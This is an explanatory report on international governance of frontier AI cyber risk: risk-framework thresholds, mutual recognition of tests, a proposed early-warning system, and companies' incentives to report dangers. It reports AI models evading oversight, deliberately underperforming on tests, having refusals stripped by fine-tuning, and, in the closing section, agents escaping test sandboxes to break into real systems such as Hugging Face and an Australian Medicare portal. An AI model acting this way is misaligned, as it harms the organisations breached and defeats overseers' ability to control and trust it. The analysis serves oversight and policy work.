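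Shanghai AI Laboratory tests whether a model could help a person who lacks some of the skills for a cyberattack, and whether it could carry out the whole attack alone, from studying the target to doing the damage. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory reported that none of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

Tse and colleagues adapt these rules for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control how the model is used, and an attacker can remove its refusals with a few steps of extra training. They therefore recommend that developers test what the model could do after a well-funded attacker has modified it, and set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

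| | EU Code of Practice | Framework 2.0 and its open-weight companion |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Each developer, under the Code's rules | The framework's two sponsors |
| Form of the threshold | Tiers of measurable capability | A yellow line and a red line |
| What the developer assesses | The model and its safeguards, given how people will get access | For open weights, the model after an attacker has modified it |
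| If the risk is too high | More safeguards, or no release | Restricted or staged release in the yellow zone, no release in the red zone |
| Legal force | A voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law | None |

The two frameworks agree on much of the procedure. Both treat cyberattacks as one of a few severe risks, and both require tests before release and a decision based on the results. They differ most in who decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU Code leaves this to each developer, so two developers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about equally capable models.

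Meta's 2025 framework depended on whether a model could "uniquely" enable an attack scenario, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), whereas Google's relied on levels of capability. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model made little difference, while a Google model giving that help would still have reached the relevant capability level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the capability levels, but Meta has since replaced its framework with one that starts from catastrophic outcomes.

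Each approach has merit. Withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equivalent. But if every developer compares its model only with those already available, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still count as a small change. To address this problem, Tse and colleagues recommend comparing new models with existing ones and also reviewing whether a series of small steps has added up to a large risk.

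### What a third country learns from a pass

Ghana's regulator might, for example, have no evaluators of its own and have to decide whether hospitals may use a model that has passed under one of these frameworks.

If a closed model has passed under the EU Code, the regulator can reasonably infer that the developer tested for cyber risk and considered its safeguards good enough. It also knows that European officials have received the developer's reasoning and can question it. It can't infer that the model is unable to help attackers, because the pass may depend on the developer monitoring users. It also doesn't know how well the safeguards work in Twi.

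Under the Chinese companion document, a green result for an open-weight model is stronger evidence about the model itself, because the developer should have considered versions with the safeguards removed. But the developer may be the only one who has checked. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits and the most intensive tests for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. They recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier.

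The green result is also a weaker guide to Ghana's own exposure than it seems. Tse and colleagues include *societal resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, among the factors that determine where a threshold should be. They accept that the same model could be below the threshold in one society and above it in another. For example, a model that helps criminals exploit a known software flaw would expose five times the share of hospitals in a country where 50% still have the flaw as in one where 10% do.

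Passing results on safety tests also go out of date. In February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory added 17 harder scenarios to its cyber tests, according to the update *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). In August, Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

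Ghana would therefore learn more from the model's test results than from knowing only that it passed. If Ghana knew what the model had achieved, in how many attempts and with which safeguards on, it could apply a threshold suited to its own hospitals. This would take perhaps a handful of people who can interpret an evaluation, far fewer than are needed to run one.

### Accepting another country's results

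Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results or certificates in place of their own. This requires tests that both countries consider equivalent. Each country must also trust the other's laboratories, usually because an accreditation body inspects them, and its law must allow regulators to rely on foreign results. Both countries need a way to suspend recognition when a laboratory makes a serious mistake.

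No such agreement exists for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The closest thing in AI is the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which companies can use across borders because accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. It shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but not what any model can do.

Some preparatory work has been done through crosswalks, which match each requirement in one standard with its equivalent in another. Singapore and the United States published one in 2023 for Singapore's testing framework and NIST's. Companies do something similar with their own practices. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework maps the company's practices to both the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework also defines systemic risk as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more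 than $1 billion in property damage. If other companies did the same, their documents might become similar before governments had agreed on shared standards.

The closest precedent is probably the Common Criteria arrangement for computer security, in which about 30 countries accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards, though in most cases only up to a fairly low level of scrutiny. Governments still want to do their own checks on more sensitive products, and they would presumably be at least as cautious about a model that can break into a power grid.

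Frontier AI also raises problems that firewalls mostly don't. A developer may update a model several times a year, so a certificate must specify the version and its safeguards. The best cyber tests contain working attacks, and a test that becomes public may end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep tests secret, but a country that can't see a test has less reason to trust the result. Governments in the testing Network might share secret tests with one another. The United States and China are much less likely to do so, although recognition between them would cover most frontier models.

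### A UN reference baseline

*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026) makes the most concrete recent proposal for the UN. Paula Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay heads Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society. They led the work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026.

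They ask the UN to develop a "common reference baseline for safety", grounded in human rights law and assembled from existing documents. They name the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the standards of ISO and NIST. Countries would then share an account of the minimum that existing rules require, and each could decide what to add. Costa Rica based its AI strategy on international frameworks in this way.

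The proposal would let a small ministry start from one document instead of reading six, and the UN would not have to negotiate a treaty. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also suggest that a few countries run cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators supervise trials of new systems together. Financial regulators already have a network that tests new products across borders. A sandbox would let regulators see each other's methods before they have to accept each other's results.

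They also want developers to release new systems only after independent tests "against agreed thresholds", to publish their safety protocols, and to report incidents. But the documents on their list contain no agreed thresholds for dangerous abilities. Under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own, and under the ISO and NIST standards the user does. A baseline assembled from these sources would consist mainly of principles, vocabulary and management routines, and somebody would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

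The choice of documents could also be a problem, because the list draws on the OECD and the G7, which do not include China, and has nothing from TC260 or Shanghai AI Laboratory. This is easy to fix, since Bogantes Zamora and Finlay give the documents only as examples and Framework 2.0's main categories already match the EU's. Getting the United States to take part would be harder, because it rejects central control of AI by international bodies. It might tolerate a reference document that requires nothing, particularly one that draws on NIST's work.

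### Who writes the standards

Countries with little AI research may suspect that common standards are simply the rules of countries with a lot of it, and there is some evidence for this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and the other three are from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. The testing Network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

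ISO's voting rules are more equal than its drafting process. Each national standards body that fully participates in its AI committee has one vote, so Rwanda could have as many votes as the United States. But the experts who draft the standards are volunteers whose employers pay for their time and travel. Google can send an engineer to every meeting for three years, while a standards office in a poor country may not be able to send anyone. An American body, ANSI, also runs the committee's secretariat.

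Chinese standards are no more open to outsiders. According to Xinhuanet, the drafters of TC260's framework came from Chinese government centres, research institutes and companies. Three of the eight contributors to Framework 2.0's open-weight companion work for Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so the company was helping to write a standard for judging itself. The document cites Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice. This may well be a good example, since Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model before it published the weights.

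Developers know things nobody else does. For example, an official who has never trained a model may not realise how quickly someone can undo its safety training. Keeping developers out of the drafting would produce worse standards, so it makes more sense to let them contribute evidence and let people who don't sell models make the final decision on thresholds.

A country can also influence the rules without doing much research. The EU builds hardly any notable models, yet OpenAI organises its risk tiers under the four headings in the EU's Code because it wants to sell in Europe. Ideas also pass between the US and China. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presented the Chinese yellow line as an extension of safeguard policies such as Anthropic's. China may increasingly influence other countries in turn. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects Chinese technical standards to have effects around the world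 because China develops so much AI.

Small countries have less market power than the EU, so they depend more on taking part in the meetings where standards are set. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose a trust fund to pay for their participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. The fund would cost little compared with almost any other spending on AI, but paying for travel wouldn't provide experts to countries that have none.

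### Other objections

A common complaint is that standards take too long. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, but Shanghai AI Laboratory needed harder cyber tests within seven months. TC260 has published three versions of its framework in three years, which shows that one country's committee can keep up reasonably well, though nearly 200 governments probably couldn't.

Different parts of a standard can change at different speeds, however. The meaning of "red line" can stay the same for a decade while technical experts replace the tests twice a year. ISO could maintain the vocabulary and management routines, and the testing institutes could maintain the tests. Easy revision also carries a risk, because owners who can tighten a document in a week can loosen it just as quickly, as the companies did with their pause pledges.

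Critics also object that management standards don't make anything less dangerous. An auditor could certify a company that was building a model capable of shutting down hospitals, if the company assessed the risk and kept good records. The critics are right, and a government that cites ISO/IEC 42001 as its protection against catastrophe has misunderstood the standard. It is still useful, because a company that keeps no records can't show whether it stayed within a limit. The EU Code goes further and requires developers to set thresholds, although they choose the level.

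Standards can also act as trade barriers. In 2003, China announced a compulsory encryption standard for wireless devices that foreign manufacturers could have used only by working with selected Chinese companies. China suspended the plan in 2004 after American objections. AI test requirements could have a similar effect if only domestic laboratories could carry out the tests, or if a test cost so much that only a company the size of Microsoft could afford it.

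World Trade Organization rules offer some protection against disguised trade barriers, because members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A common AI standard would therefore make such a barrier easier to challenge. However, these rules apply to goods, and it is doubtful that they cover a model that customers use over the internet. A common test would also reduce costs for exporters, who could test a model once instead of in 20 countries. Some rules are meant to restrict trade, such as one that keeps out models with no protection against misuse.

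There is evidence that such a rule would exclude many products. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse.

The objection that a common minimum standard will become a maximum is harder to answer. Companies may do only what the standard requires, and a government that wants more will be told that its demands go beyond the international standard. Mutual recognition makes this worse. If Kenya has agreed to accept certificates from countries with weaker tests, it can't demand a stricter test from their companies, and its own developers will ask why they should face one.

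An agreement on AI standards could let countries adopt stricter measures than it requires, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals does. Governments could also accept each other's test results only for low-risk systems, as they do in computer security, and keep the right to test the most capable models themselves. A country without evaluators would gain little from that right unless it shared an institute with its neighbours or used another country's.

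## How an international early-warning system for AI would work

A limit on dangerous abilities protects other countries only if they learn in time that a model has crossed it. Suppose a laboratory in California discovers that its newest model can break into a program that hospitals worldwide use for patient records. Hospitals in Accra and Lyon would need to fix the program before criminals got hold of that model or a rival's with the same ability.

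An early-warning system would detect dangers from AI and alert countries in time to respond. Its staff, contact lists and procedures have to be in place before a crisis. Phone calls between experts during a crisis may help a lot, but they would not reach a country whose experts know nobody in California, where many leading AI companies are based.

Several existing arrangements resemble early warning but serve different purposes. An incident database records harm that has already happened. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite figures from the OECD's incident monitor showing that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The monitor finds its cases in news reports, so part of the rise may reflect more press attention. A foresight report, such as the International AI Safety Report, covers risks years ahead and is published too rarely to warn a hospital about a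 threat it faces next week. A hotline lets governments exchange messages within minutes, but it is useful only after someone has noticed the danger.

### Five steps from signal to response

The five steps in early warning are signal, report, assessment, alert and response. Two American proposals describe them in the most detail. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) borrows a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before disclosing the flaw publicly. It divides the work among "finders", a coordinator and "defenders". *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts this design to models that companies use internally.

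A signal is evidence that a model may be dangerous. Developers' own test teams would find most signals, because they see a model long before outsiders do. Contractors, independent researchers and government institutes would find others. Mehta sorts signals into four groups:

- abilities that could help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or manipulation
- signs that a model is escaping control, for example by copying itself elsewhere or avoiding oversight
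- security breaches, such as the theft of a model
- faults in the model's training, such as hidden back doors.

The evidence would include test scores, transcripts of what the model did and security records. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments also require companies to report their hardware stocks, and legally protect employees who raise the alarm. Developers would need to run tests during training as well as before release, since they may start using a model internally as soon as training ends.

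The finder then reports to a national coordinator, an office that receives reports and passes on the serious ones. In the hospital case, the laboratory would do this privately, so defenders could start work before attackers learned what was possible. A standard form would cover where the model is in use, what it did in tests and how well the company protects it. Mehta designed such a form to give officials enough to act on without revealing trade secrets. A reasonable deadline for the report would be one day after the developer confirms the result, as it is for disease outbreaks.

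For reports too urgent to wait a day, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests copying CRITIC, an American system set up in 1959 for urgent national security information. The National Security Agency ran an automated network that delivered each message to every recipient at once and overrode less urgent traffic. An AI version would send reports to the President and the responsible technical teams at the same time, so no official in between could delay them.

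Assessment starts with a coordinator sorting the reports, which could be done within hours. Under Mehta's plan, the coordinator considers how far the damage could reach, whether anyone has broken in or might, and whether other laboratories have reported something similar. Other laboratories' reports matter because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere. Specialists would then try to reproduce the finding. In the hospital case, they would need access to the model and a copy of the records program, and the work might take several days.

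The coordinator sends an alert to the people who can reduce the danger. It should tell the maker of the records program first, because only the maker can fix the flaw. It would then tell national cybersecurity teams, then hospitals, and finally the public. The alert should name the program at risk and the kind of flaw to look for, but leave out the method of attack. Alerts to other countries should go out within hours of the assessment, through an office in each country that is staffed day and night.

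The response depends on who receives the alert. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* expects governments to fix weak points in society's defences and AI companies to reduce the immediate risk from their models. Companies that rent out computing power can tighten security, keep records and help enforce restrictions. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the government and a developer use a model's hacking ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. Mehta recommends that each group of defenders write its plans in advance, including when to disconnect a model from networks or withdraw people's access to it.

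### Test results as the signal

Using tests of dangerous abilities as a warning goes back largely to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Developers already tested models for bias, toxic language and falsehoods. The researchers, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed also testing for abilities that could contribute to disasters on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths. They listed nine such abilities, including attacking computer systems, deceiving people, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems.

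The group also proposed tests of whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. These are harder to design, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so when it has a real opportunity to do harm. As a rule of thumb, developers should therefore treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user exploited them or that the model itself pursued harmful goals.

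Developers can give this kind of warning before a dangerous model exists, because they usually train weaker models first. Suppose a developer trains three models, each with ten times as much computing power as the one before, and they complete 2%, 6% and 18% of a set of hacking tasks. If the rate keeps tripling, the next model will complete about 54%, and the developer can warn the coordinator before training it. But the pattern may not hold, as Shevlane and colleagues caution that some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so tests of small models give little notice of them.

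An early-warning system should not treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe, because a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance, so earlier tests had understated what it could do. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, and Mehta cites later experiments in which models deliberately underperformed.

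Sharing results also has risks, because a competitor can learn from a detailed score how good a coming product is and may then rush its own release. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell one another only that a model has passed a threshold, set that threshold high, and share more once the model is in use. Governments could use the same rule, so that France, for example, would learn that an American model had passed a threshold for cyberattacks but not how to build a similar one.

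Much of what the group proposed now exists in some form. In 2023, few organisations ran such tests. One was the team now called METR, which tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. Since then, governments have founded testing institutes and run joint exercises. EU law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The "yellow lines" in China's Framework 2.0 are early warnings of this kind.

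Concordia AI's monitoring platform is perhaps the closest thing to an international monitoring station. But it needs access to the models, so its warnings about most of them come after release. Mehta notes that tools a company builds purely for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime, although internal versions are often the most capable.

### Danger that builds up across companies

Testing models one at a time can miss a danger that grows across the whole industry. Mehta compares this with banking before 2008, when regulators examined individual banks but paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. To detect a similar build-up in AI, Mehta proposes scoring each internal model and adding up the scores. The main score estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

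effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry.

Suppose a laboratory has used 100 units of computing power to train a model that is highly autonomous (A = 0.9) but almost isolated (R = 0.1). Its score is 9. An older model with 40 units, moderate autonomy (A = 0.5) and many connections (R = 0.8) scores 16. The older model would therefore need stronger safeguards, even though it is less capable. Mehta adds a minimum value of R for very capable models, because an isolated model can gain connections quickly.

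Another score counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and an hour with only the public service counts as 0.2, though these weights are placeholders. If all the experts are fully independent, 250 hours with full access count for more than 1,000 hours with only the public service. A further score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

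A rapid rise in the combined damage scores of the most important laboratories would suggest that the whole industry needed tighter controls. But because A and R are relative to the current leaders, they would stay the same if every company's models became twice as autonomous together, and the total would miss much of the build-up it is meant to detect. Mehta supplements the total with trends in tests of autonomous work and reports that models have crossed danger thresholds, and these may be more useful than the total itself.

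### Plans for an international system

Most of the detailed designs cover only a single country, and even there they lack a legal basis. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommended that the US Congress assign a coordinator and strengthen reporting duties. It built on President Biden's order on AI safety, which is no longer in force. Mehta notes that neither of the two federal bodies that might run such a system has the power to demand AI incident reports, and so proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

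*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that participants in its discussions proposed early-warning systems for frontier models. In the World Internet Conference report of November 2025, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend a cross-border monitoring network, within a framework such as the UN's, through which companies and governments would share information about frontier models' abilities and about safety incidents. Countries would regularly test these models together and publish the results. Companies and research institutes would have to assess risks against a common standard while they develop models, allocate computing power and use data.

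The UN's scientific panel on AI could help to classify the risks, but it cannot demand data and would need new powers to do this well. Technical experts would discuss routine risks, specialist organisations would deal with those in their own fields, and ministers or heads of government would handle the most serious. If a catastrophe seemed possible, countries would act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict money and technology, or halt a deployment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that no international mechanism can currently do this quickly.

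The World Internet Conference's 2026 report makes a more modest and more practical proposal. Qiao and colleagues suggest that countries use common fields in incident reports to record what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of harm. Countries would also share near misses, agree which information stays confidential, name specialist contacts, and set criteria and deadlines for escalating a case. The proposed mechanisms don't include an international power to suspend research.

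Qiao and colleagues also recommend joint exercises. They cite Polaris II, an exercise in April 2026 in which the World Health Organization (WHO) and several countries practised sharing information and moving staff during a simulated outbreak. An AI exercise could begin with an invented report about the hospital program, and organisers could time how long a usable warning took to reach Accra. The exercise would need no treaty, and it would soon show whether anyone answered a ministry's emergency number.

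The 2026 plan is the better place to start because governments can adopt it piece by piece. It would not solve the problem of stopping dangerous work, but any joint action to halt research would depend on reliable reports and assessments.

A single world headquarters is unlikely. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) predicts several overlapping institutions with no authority over one another, and warns that such arrangements can leave gaps. As a result, members of the testing network might hear about a danger while Indonesia and Pakistan did not. Mehta proposes that each jurisdiction have a coordinator and that all coordinators use the same form, much as national banking supervisors apply standards they negotiated together. A shared form and a complete contact list would probably matter more than where any headquarters was.

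### How nuclear and health warnings work

Governments already run two global warning systems that could serve as models. The first dates from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), which the agency's members adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The second is the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, according to the WHO.

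| Step | Nuclear accidents | Disease and other health emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A release of radioactive material, actual or likely, that may affect another country | An event that may be a health emergency of international concern, whatever its origin |
| Report | The responsible state notifies affected states and the IAEA "forthwith" | The state notifies WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event |
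| Assessment | Each government makes its own | WHO's Director-General decides, after consulting the state and expert advisers |
| Alert | The IAEA passes the notification on at once | WHO informs governments, at first in confidence, and may declare an emergency |
| Response | Each government decides | Each government decides, with non-binding recommendations from WHO |

The nuclear convention is mainly a system for passing on facts. The notifying state gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then its likely cause, the characteristics of the release, weather forecasts and the protective measures it has taken. Every party must keep a contact point available at all times. The IAEA relays this information but does not decide how serious the accident is.

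The health system includes a judgement about severity. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* page describes how governments decide whether to notify WHO of an event. Four diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require notification. For most other events, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread internationally, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes.

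WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the rest of the procedure. WHO may use reports from other sources, but must ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the government refuses WHO's help in assessing the event, WHO should tell other countries what it knows when the risk is great enough. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in this last rule.

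To declare an emergency, WHO's Director-General must find that the event is extraordinary, that it endangers other countries through the spread of disease, and that it may need a coordinated response. If the Director-General and the affected government still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes through a formal procedure with an emergency committee. The resulting temporary recommendations expire after three months unless WHO extends them.

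### What carries over to AI

Round-the-clock contact points, fixed deadlines and a short list of questions would all work for AI. The rule that a government must report an event that might harm others, without waiting for damage, would also work. The nuclear convention also covers companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control". An AI agreement with the same wording would require the United States to report a danger from an American developer's model even if the model ran on servers in Singapore.

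Officials would need to adapt the four health questions for AI. They could ask whether the possible harm is serious, whether the ability is new or unexpected, whether people abroad could soon obtain it, and whether other countries would probably restrict the model if they knew about it. The hospital case would qualify on the first two questions alone. But nearly every frontier model is soon available abroad, so the third question would rarely separate dangerous models from safe ones. Requiring a "yes" on severity and one other question would probably work better.

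Accepting reports from outside sources would be valuable because governments and companies may have reasons to keep quiet, but it would work less well for AI than it does for nuclear accidents. In April 1986, instruments at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. An AI model inside a laboratory emits nothing that another country can measure. Independent researchers can test it only once they have access, and by then it may be in wide use.

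The biggest difference is how fast software spreads. A small model takes seconds to copy on a fast connection, and a very large open-weight model, at about one terabyte, takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Under the health rules, officials have 24 hours to report after they finish their assessment, so thousands of people could download a dangerous open-weight model before the first report was due. Developers of such models would have to report before release and keep the weights private until the coordinator had replied.

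A warning after release is less useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can withdraw a closed model. Radioactive material decays and quarantine can end an outbreak, but a copy of an open-weight model keeps its capabilities. An alert about one should therefore stay in force until hospitals and other targets have repaired their systems, rather than expire after three months.

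### Why most alerts could be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose the coordinator receives 10,000 signals, of which 1% are real. Its test catches 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless signals. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, but the calculation shows how they interact:

- Of the 100 real dangers, the test flags 90.
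- Of the 9,900 harmless signals, the test flags 495.

The coordinator would issue 585 alerts, and only 90 of them, or about 15%, would be right. After a few months, hospital managers might well stop reading them.

Suppose a second laboratory checks the 585 cases with an independent test that has the same error rates. It confirms 81 of the 90 real dangers and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about 77% of the remaining alerts are right. But the system now misses 19 real dangers instead of 10, so the coordinator should keep watching the cases that the second test rejected.

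The improvement depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If both laboratories used the same questions and scoring software, the second might repeat 80% of the first one's false alarms. It would then confirm 396 of them, and only about 17% of the alerts raised by both laboratories would be right. A second institute may therefore add little to the first one's findings if they share a benchmark.

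Countries, including rivals, have strong reason to assess signals jointly. British and Chinese evaluators who wrote their own tasks would probably share fewer mistakes than two members of one network. Governments would also find it harder to dismiss a warning as a commercial trick if both groups had confirmed it. The evaluators could exchange conclusions without revealing their secret tests, although each would still need access to the model.

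Some action makes sense before the second test. If a precaution would fully prevent the harm, it is worth taking at 15% certainty when the harm would be more than about 6.5 times as great as the burden of the precaution. At 77%, the harm need only be about 1.3 times as great. After one test, the coordinator could therefore ask the maker of the hospital program to check its code, but it should normally wait for the second before asking 100 governments to block the model.

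Collecting more reports can make a larger share of alerts false. If a strict new law brought in ten times as many harmless signals and no more real ones, fewer than 2% of first-round alerts would be right. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that companies may report too much if the definition of a dangerous ability is vague and they fear liability for not reporting. A precise threshold would spare the coordinator many of these reports.

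### Who may order what

Neither the IAEA nor WHO can order a government to act on a warning. WHO declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments took few precautions until March. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, even though WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. Without a major change of policy, the United States is unlikely to give an AI body stronger powers.

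For now, the power to act on an AI alert is split between companies and governments. A developer can delay a release or withdraw a closed model, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. The government where the developer works can order it to stop, if the law allows. Other countries can repair their own systems or block a service. But only about a fifth of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, restricting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

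Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose a joint suspension of research, which would need an authority that American and Chinese laboratories had to obey. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders to countries when it finds a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto them. A new treaty could create another authority, but only if both countries joined. The Chair's Statement from Shanghai is non-binding and creates no such authority.

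Governments could more easily agree in advance on what each would do under its own law. After a first alarming test, for example, a developer might have to keep the model's weights private and give two foreign institutes access within three days. If the institutes confirmed the danger, the developer's home government would forbid release until defenders had repaired the affected software. Under Mehta's plan, crossing a declared danger threshold similarly tightens controls at once.

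Governments would have to make these decisions well before the danger arrived. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends that American officials identify important milestones in AI development and prepare their response before anyone reaches them. *The Closing Window* argues that governments need to know when to restrain development before AI systems can automate AI research. By that standard, an agreement covering only models that could already cause a catastrophe would come too late.

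Any order to stop work would still have to come from a national or state government. An alert would stop work at a laboratory in Hangzhou only if the laboratory agreed or Chinese officials intervened. For a laboratory in San Francisco, the officials would be in Washington or Sacramento.

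## Why those who see the danger first may not report it

Warnings depend mostly on developers and the few governments that see models before release, because the research gap leaves few others able to spot the danger. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, but its government will normally learn about a dangerous model only if one of these developers or governments decides to tell it.

Many people doubt that companies will report dangers voluntarily, for three reasons:

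- A report costs the reporter something, such as a delayed product, a lawsuit or an angry government.
- Most of the benefit goes to others, such as hospitals that repair their software in time.
- Outsiders can't easily tell that a company has kept quiet.

A company that considers only its own interests will report if

B + qL > C

where C is the cost of reporting, B is the company's own benefit from it, q is the chance that someone else reveals the danger, and L is the extra loss the company then suffers for its silence. Suppose reporting costs $20 million and earns $5 million in goodwill, while exposure would cost an extra $50 million. The company gains by reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 30%. The report might save hospitals abroad $500 million, but that does not enter the calculation.

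### Who found out in 2026, and who was told

In the summer of 2026, several American developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was the first victim to come forward, announcing the breach on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

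That admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July, had found three break-ins by the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations they reached had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, staff found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

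All four happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular, which also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after a press report. Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* was about to publish them. Google had thought the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure, because the model did no harm and stopped when it recognised that the companies were real, according to a *Journal* passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of these cases.

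| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected organisation knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | Before OpenAI did | 16 July |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
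| Google, three cases | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September |

In the Australian case, delays occurred both at OpenAI and within the government. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts released to Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but the company told the government only on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it the next afternoon. The news then took until 19 September to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

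Of those 92 days, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and then nine inside the Australian government. A law requiring immediate reports would have removed only the second delay. Better monitoring by OpenAI might have saved more time, and so might a staffed contact point in Canberra.

The companies notified at least two foreign authorities, the Australian government and the European Commission. OpenAI's agent had entered the Australian government's own system. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In its statement, Google mentions the affected companies and its testing partner, but no government. Google may still have notified one, since Anthropic's July account doesn't mention the Commission either. There is no sign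 that any country was warned simply because its systems might be next.

### How well the argument holds

Reporting did lead to legal scrutiny. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and an Australian inquiry is considering whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. But much of the anger was about delay. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable. OpenAI would probably have fared better if it had called the right person earlier.

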